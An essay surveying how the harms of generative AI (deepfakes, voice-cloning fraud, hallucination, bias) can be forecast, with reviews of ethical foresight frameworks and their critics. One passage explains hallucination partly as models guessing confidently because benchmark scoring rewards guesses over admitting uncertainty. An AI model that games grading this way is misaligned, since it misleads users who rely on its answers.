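# Forecasting the Harms of Generative AI: Deepfakes, Misinformation and Bias

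## The three harms and the difficulty of forecasting them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction, usually typed in ordinary language. Familiar examples are ChatGPT for text and Midjourney for images. The wider public took notice in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Since then, people have used these tools to forge nude pictures and clone voices for telephone fraud, and the tools have produced confident false statements and answers that treat one social group worse than another. An anticipatory assessment is a structured attempt to identify and weigh such harms before they are widespread. Ethical foresight is the family of methods that combine forecasts of a technology's uses with moral evaluation of them. How well these approaches can work depends on the harm, and deepfakes, misinformation and bias pose quite different forecasting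 problems.

### How one system produces all three

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024), a review of 179 documents, applies the term "generative AI" to large models that turn text into more text, or into images, code, audio, video or 3D objects. These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers show the network an example with something missing, compare its guess with the real thing, and use an algorithm to adjust the connection strengths (the "weights") so that the next guess is closer. They repeat this an enormous number of times. For text, the missing part is the next word. For images, developers usually add random noise to a picture and train the network to remove it. The finished model can then start from pure noise and, guided by a caption, remove it step by step to produce a realistic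 image of an event that never happened. Voice and video models apply similar methods to sound and to sequences of frames, and a short recording of a real person can be enough for a model to imitate their voice.

Developers call this stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, the next stage is post-training, in which developers adjust the weights again to favor outputs that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness. They then build a product around the model, often with filters to block harmful requests and outputs.

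Pre-training rewards a network for producing output like the material it learned from, and this measure doesn't separate a true sentence from a false one that reads just as well. An image model can produce a deepfake when asked for a senator in handcuffs, and it may get some of the labels wrong on a diagram of the heart. Asked for "a doctor", it may return mostly men if most of the doctors in its training pictures were men. Developers can narrow the range of what a model produces, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to the removal of sexual material from training data as an effective obstacle to fake nudes. But customers pay for the general ability to make a convincing picture of a person, which is equally useful to forgers.

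### What a forecaster has to know about each harm

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that somebody has made or altered with AI so that it falsely appears to record a real person or event. Synthetic media is the wider term for all AI-generated images, audio and video, deceptive or not. Deepfakes usually do harm because somebody wants them to. It is fairly easy to forecast the technical side, because anyone can check what the tools can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. It is harder to forecast who would bother to make a harmful deepfake, against whom, at what cost, and who would stop them, because testing the model can't answer those questions.

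Forecasting harm from the realism of deepfakes can also mislead. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, points out that pornographic deepfakes injure the women they depict even when viewers do not believe them. A forecaster who asked only when fakes would become good enough to fool people would put the start of that harm too late. The liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains when he can dismiss a real recording as fake, requires no fake at all.

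Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent; disinformation is the deliberate kind. Forecasting disinformation again means guessing what people will do. But language models also produce falsehoods that nobody asked for, called hallucinations, and theory helps a good deal in forecasting these.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the matter into a sorting problem. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now imagine a test, half of it valid statements from the training text and half random errors, where the task is to tell which is which. One can use any language model to take this test, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") be the share of wrong verdicts. Then the share of errors among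 the statements that the model itself generates satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration in the model's probabilities and is normally small after pre-training.

With birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the true date from the others, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is large, and a model that answers anyway will mostly be wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text was true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

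Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the way models are graded discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and models that guess rank higher than models that leave blanks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this alongside two other findings, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof means hallucination can't be eliminated, but the signals suggest it could still be reduced a lot. A forecaster could predict from the training method alone that models would make false statements, and that these would cluster around rarely mentioned facts,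 but not how many people would rely on them or for what.

Generative AI can be biased without anyone intending harm. Hagendorff found that fairness was by far the most discussed of 19 topics in the literature on generative AI, which blames bias on slanted training data that carries over into the model's output. Bias can cause representational harm, which demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, and allocative harm, which denies a group jobs, loans or other goods. Bias is easier to forecast in one respect, because researchers can measure it before release. For example, they can submit the same job application a thousand times under names that suggest different groups and compare the scores. But this measures only the model's output, and an unfair score doesn't deny anyone a job until an employer acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap",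 meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Forecasters of any new technology also face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

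Restricting a technology involves an information problem and a power problem. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harms to justify a restriction. By the time the harms are clear, firms and customers have organized themselves around the technology as it is, and they resist restrictions.

Generative AI had little time between its early stage, when harms are hard to foresee, and widespread use, when a technology is hard to change. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch. The difficulty of changing a model also depends on how its developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter it, add a filter or withdraw it at any time. An open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, cannot be recalled, and users can remove its safeguards. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*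 (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power beneath the dilemma and questions whether they still hold. Generative AI gives some support to the doubt about time, because developers can still change a hosted model after it is in wide use.

Taken literally, the dilemma would make it impossible to control any technology, but regulators have controlled some. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of cases and finds that regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine emits known pollutants. They struggled when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile tool, as with the effect of smartphones on adolescent social and sexual behavior. They also struggled with technologies that are diffuse and hard to define, including artificial intelligence. By this reasoning,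 cloned-voice fraud should be among the easier cases, since criminals impersonated people over the telephone long before they had AI, while fake nudes that pupils make of their classmates look much harder.

The telephone is the standard example of a tool whose uses differed greatly from what people expected. People mostly used it to talk to each other, but White's *News and Entertainment by Telephone (1876-1930)* collects early predictions that it would deliver news and entertainment. In March 1876 the *New York Times* expected it to bring "the Italian opera, the Federal Congress, and his favorite preacher" into a man's house. In 1890 an executive of the telephone company AT&T hoped to sell music on tap. Some entrepreneurs built such services. Budapest had a telephone newspaper from 1893, and London's service still had about 2,000 subscribers in 1923. The American services had closed before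 radio broadcasting began. For decades the signal was too weak. Engineers solved this by perfecting the vacuum-tube amplifier, but the same tube made radio possible, and radio reached more people for less money.

Floridi and Strait (2020) conclude in *Ethical Foresight Analysis* that designers do not settle a technology's uses alone. Groups of users adopt it for their own purposes, as when the different needs of racers and cautious riders led to different bicycle frames. Users have the most freedom to do this just after a technology appears, when forecasters most want to know how it will be used.

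One early forecast of how people would use the telephone was right. A *Boston Globe* reporter pictured a man in his office telephoning his wife to have his bag sent to the station. But readers had no good way to tell this forecast from the wrong ones.

### Forecasts, scenarios and risk assessments

Researchers do not always distinguish forecasts from scenarios. Floridi and Strait, for example, describe scenario analysis as a way to "forecast likely scenarios". The distinction matters because being wrong is a fair criticism of a forecast but not of a scenario.

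A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that British banks will report more than £100 million in losses to cloned-voice fraud for 2027. Scoring it requires a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. Here the rule would have to specify whose figures count and how a bank establishes that a voice was cloned. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence about whether the probability was right, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

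A scenario is a short story about a plausible future, written to explore what could happen, not to predict what will. For example, a head teacher might learn that pupils have been sharing fake nude pictures of a classmate, and discover that no school rule covers it. The story isn't a forecast for any particular school, but it is useful if it leads a reader to check the rules. Genus and Stirling find that advocates of "responsible innovation" also understand anticipation as exploring possibilities rather than predicting.

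A risk assessor starts with an existing list of possible harms and estimates how likely and how severe each one is, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. Good assessments often borrow from the other two methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its chapter on future capabilities, used forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. It also used four scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

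### Four questions for judging a forecast

Warnings about generative AI come in all these forms, and many come with no date. Comparing them fairly means putting the same questions to each:

1. Did anyone name the harm in advance?
2. Did they get its form and its victims right?
3. Did they get its size and timing right?
4. Did anyone do anything in time?

Naming a harm in advance earns only modest credit, because with enough commentators someone will have mentioned nearly every harm, as the *Globe* reporter did. Forecasting its form and victims matters more, because protections are designed for particular abuses and particular people. A warning that deepfakes will smear politicians leads to rules about campaign advertising, which do nothing for a teenage girl whose classmates have a deepfake app. The clearest failures concern size and timing. They include the false alarm, a forecast harm that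 does not occur, and the missed harm, which occurs without anyone having forecast it. Whether anyone acts on a warning tests the audience more than the forecaster, since even a fully accurate warning can protect nobody.

An answer to the fourth question can undermine the answer to the third. A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it, so from outside it looks like a false alarm. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that splicing DNA between organisms might release something catastrophic. Researchers paused, assessed the danger, tightened laboratory safety and went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether this was good management or luck, and a skeptic would add that there may never have been any danger. A comparison with a place or period where people ignored the warning can help tell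 these explanations apart, as can evidence that the harm was stopped, such as a log of requests that a filter refused. Without either, the forecast's score should be "unknown".

Unrecorded harm causes a different error, because it makes a correct forecast look exaggerated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no comprehensive, reliable statistics on how often fake content hurts people. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims, especially of fraud, often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Surveys capture some of the harm that the databases miss. In one survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The databases can also overstate the growth of harm. The monthly count in the OECD's incident monitor has climbed steeply since 2021, but some of that increase could come from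 journalists paying more attention.

Bias is probably the least well recorded of the three harms outside the laboratory. The target of a fake nude may come across the picture, but a job applicant whom a model has unfairly marked down sees only a rejection letter, with nothing to compare it to.

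## How frameworks for ethical foresight work

In 2005, most ethicists of technology were writing about problems that users had already run into, such as hacking and online privacy, and policymakers largely ignored their work. That year the philosopher Jim Moor urged ethicists to assess new technologies repeatedly as they developed, working with scientists and engineers, instead of waiting for the technologies to mature. Over the next twenty years, funders in the United States and Europe supported a lot of this kind of work, and several groups of ethicists wrote procedures for doing it. These procedures start from a description of a new technology and produce a list of ethical problems, sometimes ranked and sometimes with advice.

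### Harms built into a technology and harms that depend on use

An assessor first has to decide how much guessing to allow. The philosopher Philip Brey describes two approaches in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012). In the generic approach, the assessor considers only features that all or nearly all versions of the technology will share. For example, engineers could tell early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever reactors they built. In the forecasting approach, the assessor also predicts particular products and uses, and looks for ethical problems in those. An ethicist might forecast that doctors will use nanoparticles to carry a drug to one part of the body, and then work out whom that could harm.

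Generic findings are safer because they describe the technology as it already exists, but there are fewer of them. Hallucination, for example, is a generic issue of language models. Kalai and colleagues derived it from the way developers train the models, without assuming anything about who would use them or why. An assessor could not have predicted in the same way that a schoolboy would make a fake nude of a classmate, because that required thinking about schools, phones and teenagers.

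Brey thinks specific issues can matter more than generic ones. For example, he thinks the specific problems of nuclear weapons and power probably matter more than the generic problems of nuclear technology. He therefore prefers the forecasting approach, to the extent that the forecasts are reliable. However, Brey (2017) concedes in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* that foresight studies have often been "completely off" and that nobody had yet tested the current methods thoroughly, although he expects forecasts one to five years ahead to do better than thirty-year forecasts. Some ethicists doubt the forecasts so much that they would not base ethics on them at all.

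### Checklists, scenarios and pooled studies

Brey reviewed three earlier procedures before proposing his own. They differ a good deal in how far ahead the assessor tries to look.

Ethical technology assessment involves little forecasting. Palm and Hansson (2006), in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*, proposed that an ethicist should keep talking to a technology's developers, from early research until well after launch. A checklist of nine issues guides the conversations: the dissemination and use of information; control, influence and power; social contact patterns; privacy; sustainability; human reproduction; gender, minorities and justice; international relations; and human values. When a feature of the technology seems to conflict with an accepted moral principle, the ethicist tells the developers, who can change the design. Palm and Hansson want the ethicist to apply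 several moral theories and report where these lead to different advice.

Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey (2015) point out in *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment* that Palm and Hansson disclaim any "crystal ball ambitions" and base their method on what people already know about the technology. This requires few resources and keeps assessors from guessing wrong, but it limits how early they can warn of harm.

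Brey mainly criticizes Palm and Hansson for not specifying what the ethicist has to learn from the developers, or how to get from that knowledge to a moral judgment. He also finds their checklist too short, since it leaves out autonomy, human dignity and informed consent. This gap matters for deepfakes because an ethicist could file fake nudes under privacy or gender, but no item on the list would prompt anyone to ask whether people could use the tool to humiliate somebody. Floridi and Strait worry more that most of the informants are developers, who may overlook or play down a harm that an outsider would see at once.

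Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding (2010) look much further ahead, to a time when they expect morality to have changed. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, they object that many forecasters concentrate on "hard" impacts, which they can measure, such as effects on health and safety. New technologies also have "soft" impacts on people's roles, norms and identities. Privacy, for example, may come to matter less in a society where personal information is everywhere. An ethicist who judges the technology of 2030 by the morality of 2010 could be applying standards that few people still hold.

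The techno-ethical scenarios approach of Boenink and her colleagues has three steps. First, the assessor sketches the "moral landscape", meaning the beliefs, practices and rules that currently bear on the technology. Second, the assessor anticipates the arguments about it, using a catalog that Swierstra and Rip compiled from past controversies. The assessor lists what promoters promise, then critics' usual objections (it won't work, it violates somebody's rights, the benefits will go to the wrong people), then the likely replies. Third, the assessor judges which resolution of the argument is most plausible. The result is a story about how the technology and the moral debate develop together. The story Boenink and her colleagues wrote follows medical experiments on human beings in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030.

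This amounts to predicting a public argument. Brey objects that public arguments are a poor guide to what is wrong, because people argue about imaginary dangers and overlook real ones when a technology is complex or opaque. Biased scoring of job applicants seems to support his objection. Few applicants learn of it, so an assessor who follows the likely controversies could easily miss the harm. Another problem with the third step is that if people got used to fake nudes, the assessor would record the debate as closed, even though the women in the pictures would be no better off. Floridi and Strait add that past controversies mislead an assessor when a technology has few precedents, or when the people it affects barely appear in the earlier literature.

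In ETICA, a European project on emerging information technologies, Bernd Stahl and colleagues mostly collected other people's forecasts from government papers, research articles, and companies' published visions of the future. They also measured which technologies and ethical terms tended to appear together in the academic literature. They used these results to draw up a table of expected products and the issues each would raise. For robots, the table might list household servants, companions and soldiers, plus general issues such as the privacy of anyone near a robot's sensors. The team then examined the issues from the perspectives of law, gender, institutional ethics and technology assessment, ranked them, and wrote recommendations for policymakers.

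Stahl and colleagues reasoned that many studies together would be more reliable than any one study, which has its own biases and gaps. Pooling cancels errors when the sources make them independently, but people who write about the future read each other, and a hundred articles that repeat one company's promise provide little more evidence than one. Brey doubts that pooling these texts counts as futures research, because most of the academic ones came from ethics and computer science journals and used no forecasting method. He thinks assessors should examine each prediction before building on it, although he grants that the project did this for some. He also noticed that much of the analysis ended up being about generic features. Floridi and Strait found the recommendations too broad to act on, such as the advice to realize "that ethical issues are context-dependent".

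### Brey's three levels

Brey's own method, anticipatory technology ethics, borrows from all three. The assessor first forecasts, then identifies ethical issues, then evaluates them. In optional later stages, the assessor feeds the findings back into the design, assigns responsibilities to the people involved, or advises policymakers.

The assessor works at three levels throughout the assessment. The technology level covers general techniques, such as splitting atomic nuclei. The artifact level covers the things people make with those techniques, such as reactors and bombs. The application level covers how particular people use an artifact for a particular purpose. For example, a doctor can use morphine to relieve a patient's pain or to end the patient's life, and only the application level distinguishes the two uses.

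Brey thinks consulting engineers is enough at the technology level, because they know best what the techniques can do. In 2017, though, he cited a warning from another ethicist, Federica Lucivero, that scientists and engineers tend to give optimistic accounts that help them sell their ideas. The other two levels require forecasts. The assessor reads existing forecasting studies, then surveys experts or brings them together for discussion. Brey wants historians, sociologists and marketing specialists included as well as engineers. Science fiction can also be a source of ideas, provided someone checks whether they are feasible.

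To identify issues, the assessor compares these descriptions with a list of moral values, each defined in terms that a person can check. Brey, for example, defines information privacy as the right to control access to one's personal information, so the assessor asks whether people will have that control. His checklist is much longer than Palm and Hansson's and includes psychological harm, human dignity, equal treatment and support for democratic institutions. He admits that no checklist is complete, and also recommends searching the ethics literature and drawing on the moral intuitions of the people involved.

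In the evaluation stage, the assessor considers how serious each issue is, how likely it is to matter in society, and where values conflict.

### Voice cloning at each level

Brey did not write about voice cloning, but it suits the method well, because one technique has led to very different products and uses.

At the technology level, the assessor starts from the fact that a short recording is enough to copy a voice. Some consequences follow whatever anyone builds with the technique. A familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, and a voice can be copied without the speaker taking part. If privacy means control over personal information, anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has already lost some of that control, and people can't easily change their voice as they would a password. The assessor would also ask whose voices the developers trained the model on,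 whether those people agreed, and whether the model works as well for speakers of languages with few recordings. An assessor who looked only at particular products or crimes might treat each as a separate problem and miss that they all come from the same loss of trust in voices. A weakness of working at this level is that it doesn't identify specific victims.

At the artifact level, the assessor considers products, such as a website that clones a voice from an uploaded clip, a dubbing tool for film studios, a phone feature for people who are losing their speech, or a model that anyone can download. These products use much the same technique but differ in design. The website can make the speaker read out a random sentence before it copies the voice, and its owner can keep a record of who made what. Anyone who downloads the model can remove such checks. But the website's owner may hold a large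 store of customers' voice recordings, which thieves could steal. An assessor at the technology level would miss this risk because the technique does not require such a store. An assessor who thought only about misuse would probably miss it too, because the store puts people at risk even when every customer behaves well.

At the application level, Brey distinguishes problems with the intended use, side effects on users, and harm to people who do not use the product. A publisher might use a copy of a narrator's voice to read audiobooks she never recorded, which raises the questions of whether she agreed to it and how she will earn a living. A widower who talks every evening to a copy of his wife's voice may find it harder to grieve. A fraudster might copy a young man's voice from a video, phone his grandmother and say that he is in jail and needs bail money. The grandson then loses control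 of his voice and the grandmother loses her savings, although neither of them uses the product.

The analysis includes the grandmother only at this level, which lets the assessor see protections that have nothing to do with AI. The grandmother could hang up and call her grandson back, and her bank could hold an unusual transfer for a day. But the assessor also has to guess most at this level. For example, fraudsters might not bother to clone a voice if a bad phone line and a frightened tone work well enough.

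The evaluation stage shows why the assessor needs all three levels. Requiring the speaker to read out a sentence would stop a fraudster who has only a video clip, but it would also stop a woman with motor neuron disease who can no longer speak and wants to recreate her old voice from family videos. The assessor finds this conflict by comparing a safeguard from the artifact level with a user from the application level. In the optional stages, the assessor might propose an exception for patients whose doctor vouches for them, and divide responsibility for fraud among the developer, the telephone company and the bank.

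Such an assessment would answer only some of the four questions for judging a forecast. It would name the harm in advance and could plausibly get the form and the victims right, but it would not give the size or the timing. Brey's ideal is a "systematic timed prediction" of future products and uses, though he does not explain how to date or quantify them. The example also makes the method look better than it is, because anyone writing in 2026 already knows that fraudsters took up cloned voices. An assessor ten years earlier would have had the grandmother's case on a long list, with little to distinguish it from the widower's.

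### Revising the method in use

The EU-funded TechEthos project (2021–2023) adopted Brey's method to assess climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) report several problems with the method in *From speculation to reality*. They write that Brey makes too much of the foresight work optional, relies heavily on experts and says too little about how the choice of time horizon changes the findings. They also found that his focus on harm makes it difficult to see who gets a technology's benefits and who bears its burdens. The team considered his three levels imprecise and replaced them with five, ranging from a whole family of technologies, such as climate engineering, to a single case of use.

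The biggest change Umbrello and colleagues make is to replace likely futures with plausible ones. They ask who considers a future likely, on what evidence and with what motives. They write contrasting scenarios so that experts and members of the public can argue about which developments they would welcome. Their suspicion of likelihood claims is reasonable, since an expert can present a hope as an estimate. But nobody can hold an assessor accountable for a scenario that doesn't happen, and without likelihoods an assessor can say very little about the size and timing of a harm.

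Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, combine the revised method with two others to make the TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Model. One is ethical impact assessment, in which developers work through a set of ethical questions with the project's stakeholders. The other is futures studies, from which they take backcasting, which means starting from a desirable future and working out which steps would lead to it. They add what TechEthos learned from expert interviews, scenario workshops and a game that members of the public played in six countries.

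The model has eleven elements, which the assessor can take in any order. Several are close to Brey's, such as describing the technology and identifying the values at stake. In others, the assessor studies the people involved, for example by finding companies through LinkedIn and going through their websites and videos to see what future they have in mind. Near the end, the assessor writes questions for designers to answer. The assessor also has to consider the harm of not using a technology. Without machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example, climate change may do more damage. For voice cloning, the assessor would consider the woman with motor neuron disease from the start, rather than as an exception to a safeguard against fraud.

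Bhalla and colleagues say the model's effectiveness is unknown. Nobody in industry had tested or adopted it when they wrote.

### Foresight inside a company

Ethicists designed most of these methods for research projects and governments, but companies make most generative AI products. Floridi and Strait, who had a grant from Facebook, reviewed six families of method with companies in mind. These were the three that Brey reviewed, Brey's own, and two older families. The first of the older families collects predictions from a crowd. In the Delphi method, a facilitator questions experts who do not talk to each other, then sends them a summary of their anonymous answers for another round, until a short list of likely outcomes remains. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as the forecast. Google and Microsoft have used internal prediction markets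 to forecast product launch dates. The second is technology assessment, the broad study of how a technology will affect industry, the environment and society, sometimes with the public taking part.

Foresight methods that consult outsiders are hard to use when a company wants to keep an unreleased product secret. If the company tells them too little, they will misunderstand the product and their forecasts will be less useful. Technology assessment with public participation also takes a long time, so Floridi and Strait think it suits governments better than firms.

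Nearly all the methods share other weaknesses. They rarely specify who inside a firm should do the work. They do not specify whose morality to apply, which is awkward for a company that sells the same product in dozens of countries. They also do not account for who makes a technology. Facebook's dating service, for example, raised questions about combining data across Facebook's products that would not arise for a small dating company. The biggest weakness is that the methods depend on long interviews and candid discussion, while companies profit from launching first. Floridi and Strait do not think any method can fully overcome this.

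Floridi and Strait report Katie Shilton's finding that designers usually need a prototype before they can begin an ethical evaluation, and by then they have often settled some of the choices they would be evaluating. This is the Collingridge dilemma at the scale of a single product. To partly offset the cost of interviews, Floridi and Strait suggest simulation, in which a firm could build AI agents that behave like malicious users and attack a test version of the product. This only works when the firm can define in advance what would count as a failure.

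In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) criticize computer scientists for mentioning possible harms but rarely acting on them. They propose a four-step procedure for AI practitioners called P-FAGE, which stands for planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. They think teams neglect planning most, and they illustrate it with an invented case in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting to see a counselor.

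Before forecasting, the planners have to decide whom to involve, what counts as part of the system, which outcomes to consider, which foresight methods to use and how they will respond to harm. These decisions largely determine what they will find. If they invite transgender veterans, they may learn that the chatbot serves some users badly. If they count the counseling service as part of the system, they may foresee that veterans will come to depend on the chatbot and drop out of counseling. If they look beyond technical errors, they may see that managers could use the chatbot's popularity as a reason to cut appointments. They also decide in advance what should happen when a user is in danger, including whether anyone calls the police.

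In the foresight step, the team writes statements or stories about what could go wrong and judges how likely and how desirable each one is. In the third step, it reduces the harms it can address itself and brings in other people to help with the rest. If the remaining risk is too high, the team should consider abandoning the system. Otherwise, it sets up monitoring and a way for users to report problems. The final step is evaluation.

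Katzman and colleagues expect competition to discourage firms from taking these steps, so they propose enforcing them by law. If an AI tool caused harm, regulators would examine how the team had worked and hold the developer liable if it had skipped a step or done one badly. They leave open what standard regulators should apply, and without one a firm could satisfy the law with paperwork alone. Even then, they argue, auditors could examine the paperwork after a harm occurred.

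### Who checks the forecasts

Forecasters are unlikely to improve if they never learn how their earlier forecasts turned out, yet none of these frameworks requires anyone to compare forecasts with events. Brey's stages and ETICA's both end with advice to designers and policymakers. Writers of techno-ethical scenarios may revisit their story, but they don't have to. Palm and Hansson come closest among the earlier methods because they keep the ethicist at work after launch, when harms start to appear, but an ethicist who has made no predictions has nothing to compare with those harms. The TechEthos model includes an "efficacy study", but Bhalla and colleagues use it to check whether the exercise changed anything, such as the developers' practices, rather than whether the forecasts were accurate.

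Katzman and colleagues leave out any comparison of forecasts with outcomes, because scoring a team for accuracy would penalize it when a forecast leads people to prevent the harm, which is a success. They would rather have evaluators examine how the team ran the exercise, what it recorded, and whether it acted on its findings. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to forecasts that nobody acted on or harms that nobody foresaw, and evaluators could count both. A team judged only on its process could consult everyone, document everything, spend a year guarding against the wrong harm and still pass. Katzman and colleagues seem to recognize some of this. In their veterans case, evaluators find out which foresight techniques "identified real harms", which would be hard to do without comparing the team's list with what happened.

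Of the methods in Floridi and Strait's review, only prediction markets require a way to check forecasts against what happened. The organizer has to decide who won before paying anyone, so each question needs a rule from the start for judging the outcome. As of 2020, Floridi and Strait had found no recorded use of a market to forecast the ethical outcomes of a technology.

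## Whether ethicists should try to forecast

Some scholars conclude from unchecked forecasts that ethicists should stop forecasting, or at least do far less of it. Most of their arguments go back to a dispute over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. By 2009 the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complained that most of this work was too futuristic and dwelt on inventions such as devices that read thoughts. Scholars now make the same arguments about AI.

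### The "if" that disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann noticed that ethicists would often begin a sentence with "if" and end it with a demand. One of his examples in *If and Then* (2007) concerns research on aging. If doctors could ever make people immortal, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann accepts that. But he objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however remote its chance of success. His argument runs roughly as follows:

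1. A problem that a future technology would cause gives people a reason to act now only if they have good grounds to expect the technology.
2. Speculative ethicists offer few such grounds. Some argue that because nobody can show the technology is impossible, everybody should prepare for it.
3. So their conclusions give nobody a reason to act now.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. The public and politicians first used evidence about present conditions to convince themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life underwater.

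This argument leaves room for forecasts that come with evidence for the "if". Nordmann allows for "reasonable extrapolations", which he thinks an ethicist can recognize by looking at the present, for example at the visions behind research that is already being funded. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) notes that even critics of speculative ethics accept some controlled speculation. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, *Speculating about technology in ethics*, suggests controlling it by having ethicists recommend less in practice the more they have to imagine about a technology. Imagining a pill that safely cures fatigue can help an ethicist think about what surgeons owe their patients, but it can't settle what a surgeons' college should advise about modafinil, a real drug with side effects that vary from person to person.

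The first premise is also too strict when the possible harm is very large. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, notes that emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Price thinks the burden of proof should be lopsided whenever one kind of error is far worse than the other, whereas Nordmann complains that enthusiasts shift it onto doubters. Price recognizes that his principle could become absurd, since a large enough imaginary disaster would justify forbidding almost anything, and he relies on experts to say when a probability is too small to matter. Forecasters who follow the principle can act on a lower probability, but someone still has to estimate it.

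Nordmann's judgment of what was credible has not held up well. In 2007 he dismissed a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years, as "incredible". Eighteen years later, the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) that developers were on a path to AI with a human-like breadth of skills. This doesn't justify moving from "not impossible" to "prepare for it", but it does show that dismissing a future as incredible is also a forecast, and that nobody checks those forecasts either.

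### Repeating the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, thinks critics often help sell the products they criticize. Critics tend to learn about a new product from its promoters, who exaggerate. A critic who warns that the product will be terrifyingly powerful repeats the exaggeration as a warning, and overlooks the harm the product does when it fails. In 2021 Vinsel named this "criti-hype", which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype".

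*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, gives the example of emotion recognition software, which supposedly reads feelings from faces. US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law written around that fear would not protect job applicants, whom the software can harm even when it is inaccurate.

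Vinsel advises researchers to begin with people who are suffering now and then ask what part technology plays. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, an account of this advice on the National Education Policy Center's site, the education researcher Neil Selwyn admits that he has been tempted to criticize emotion detectors for classrooms, which hardly any school uses. He doubts that critics kept the detectors out of schools, because he thinks many such products exist mainly to attract investors. Cases like this make it harder to conclude that a predicted harm didn't happen because the forecast helped prevent it.

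Lazar replies that a projection of what would follow if a system could do something cannot plausibly add to the hype, but he dismisses the risk too quickly. Nordmann's paper gives many examples of conditional projections that came to be treated as if the condition had been met. Nordmann and Rip think that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate because the debate made their promises more credible. Lazar is more convincing when he says that shouting "hype" doesn't refute progress that people can see. A critic can test a voice cloner by cloning a voice, so criti-hype is much easier to avoid with products like that than with promises of immortality.

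### Future harms against present ones

Nordmann called ethical concern a "scarce and valuable resource". Nordmann and Rip write that nanoethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can alter a patient's mood and even personality.

Since 2023, critics have made a similar charge against warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it in two premises:

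1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms that AI causes today.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. On the second premise, they grant that some distraction is possible but don't think attention is always zero-sum. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so the review isn't neutral, though its examples are easy to check.

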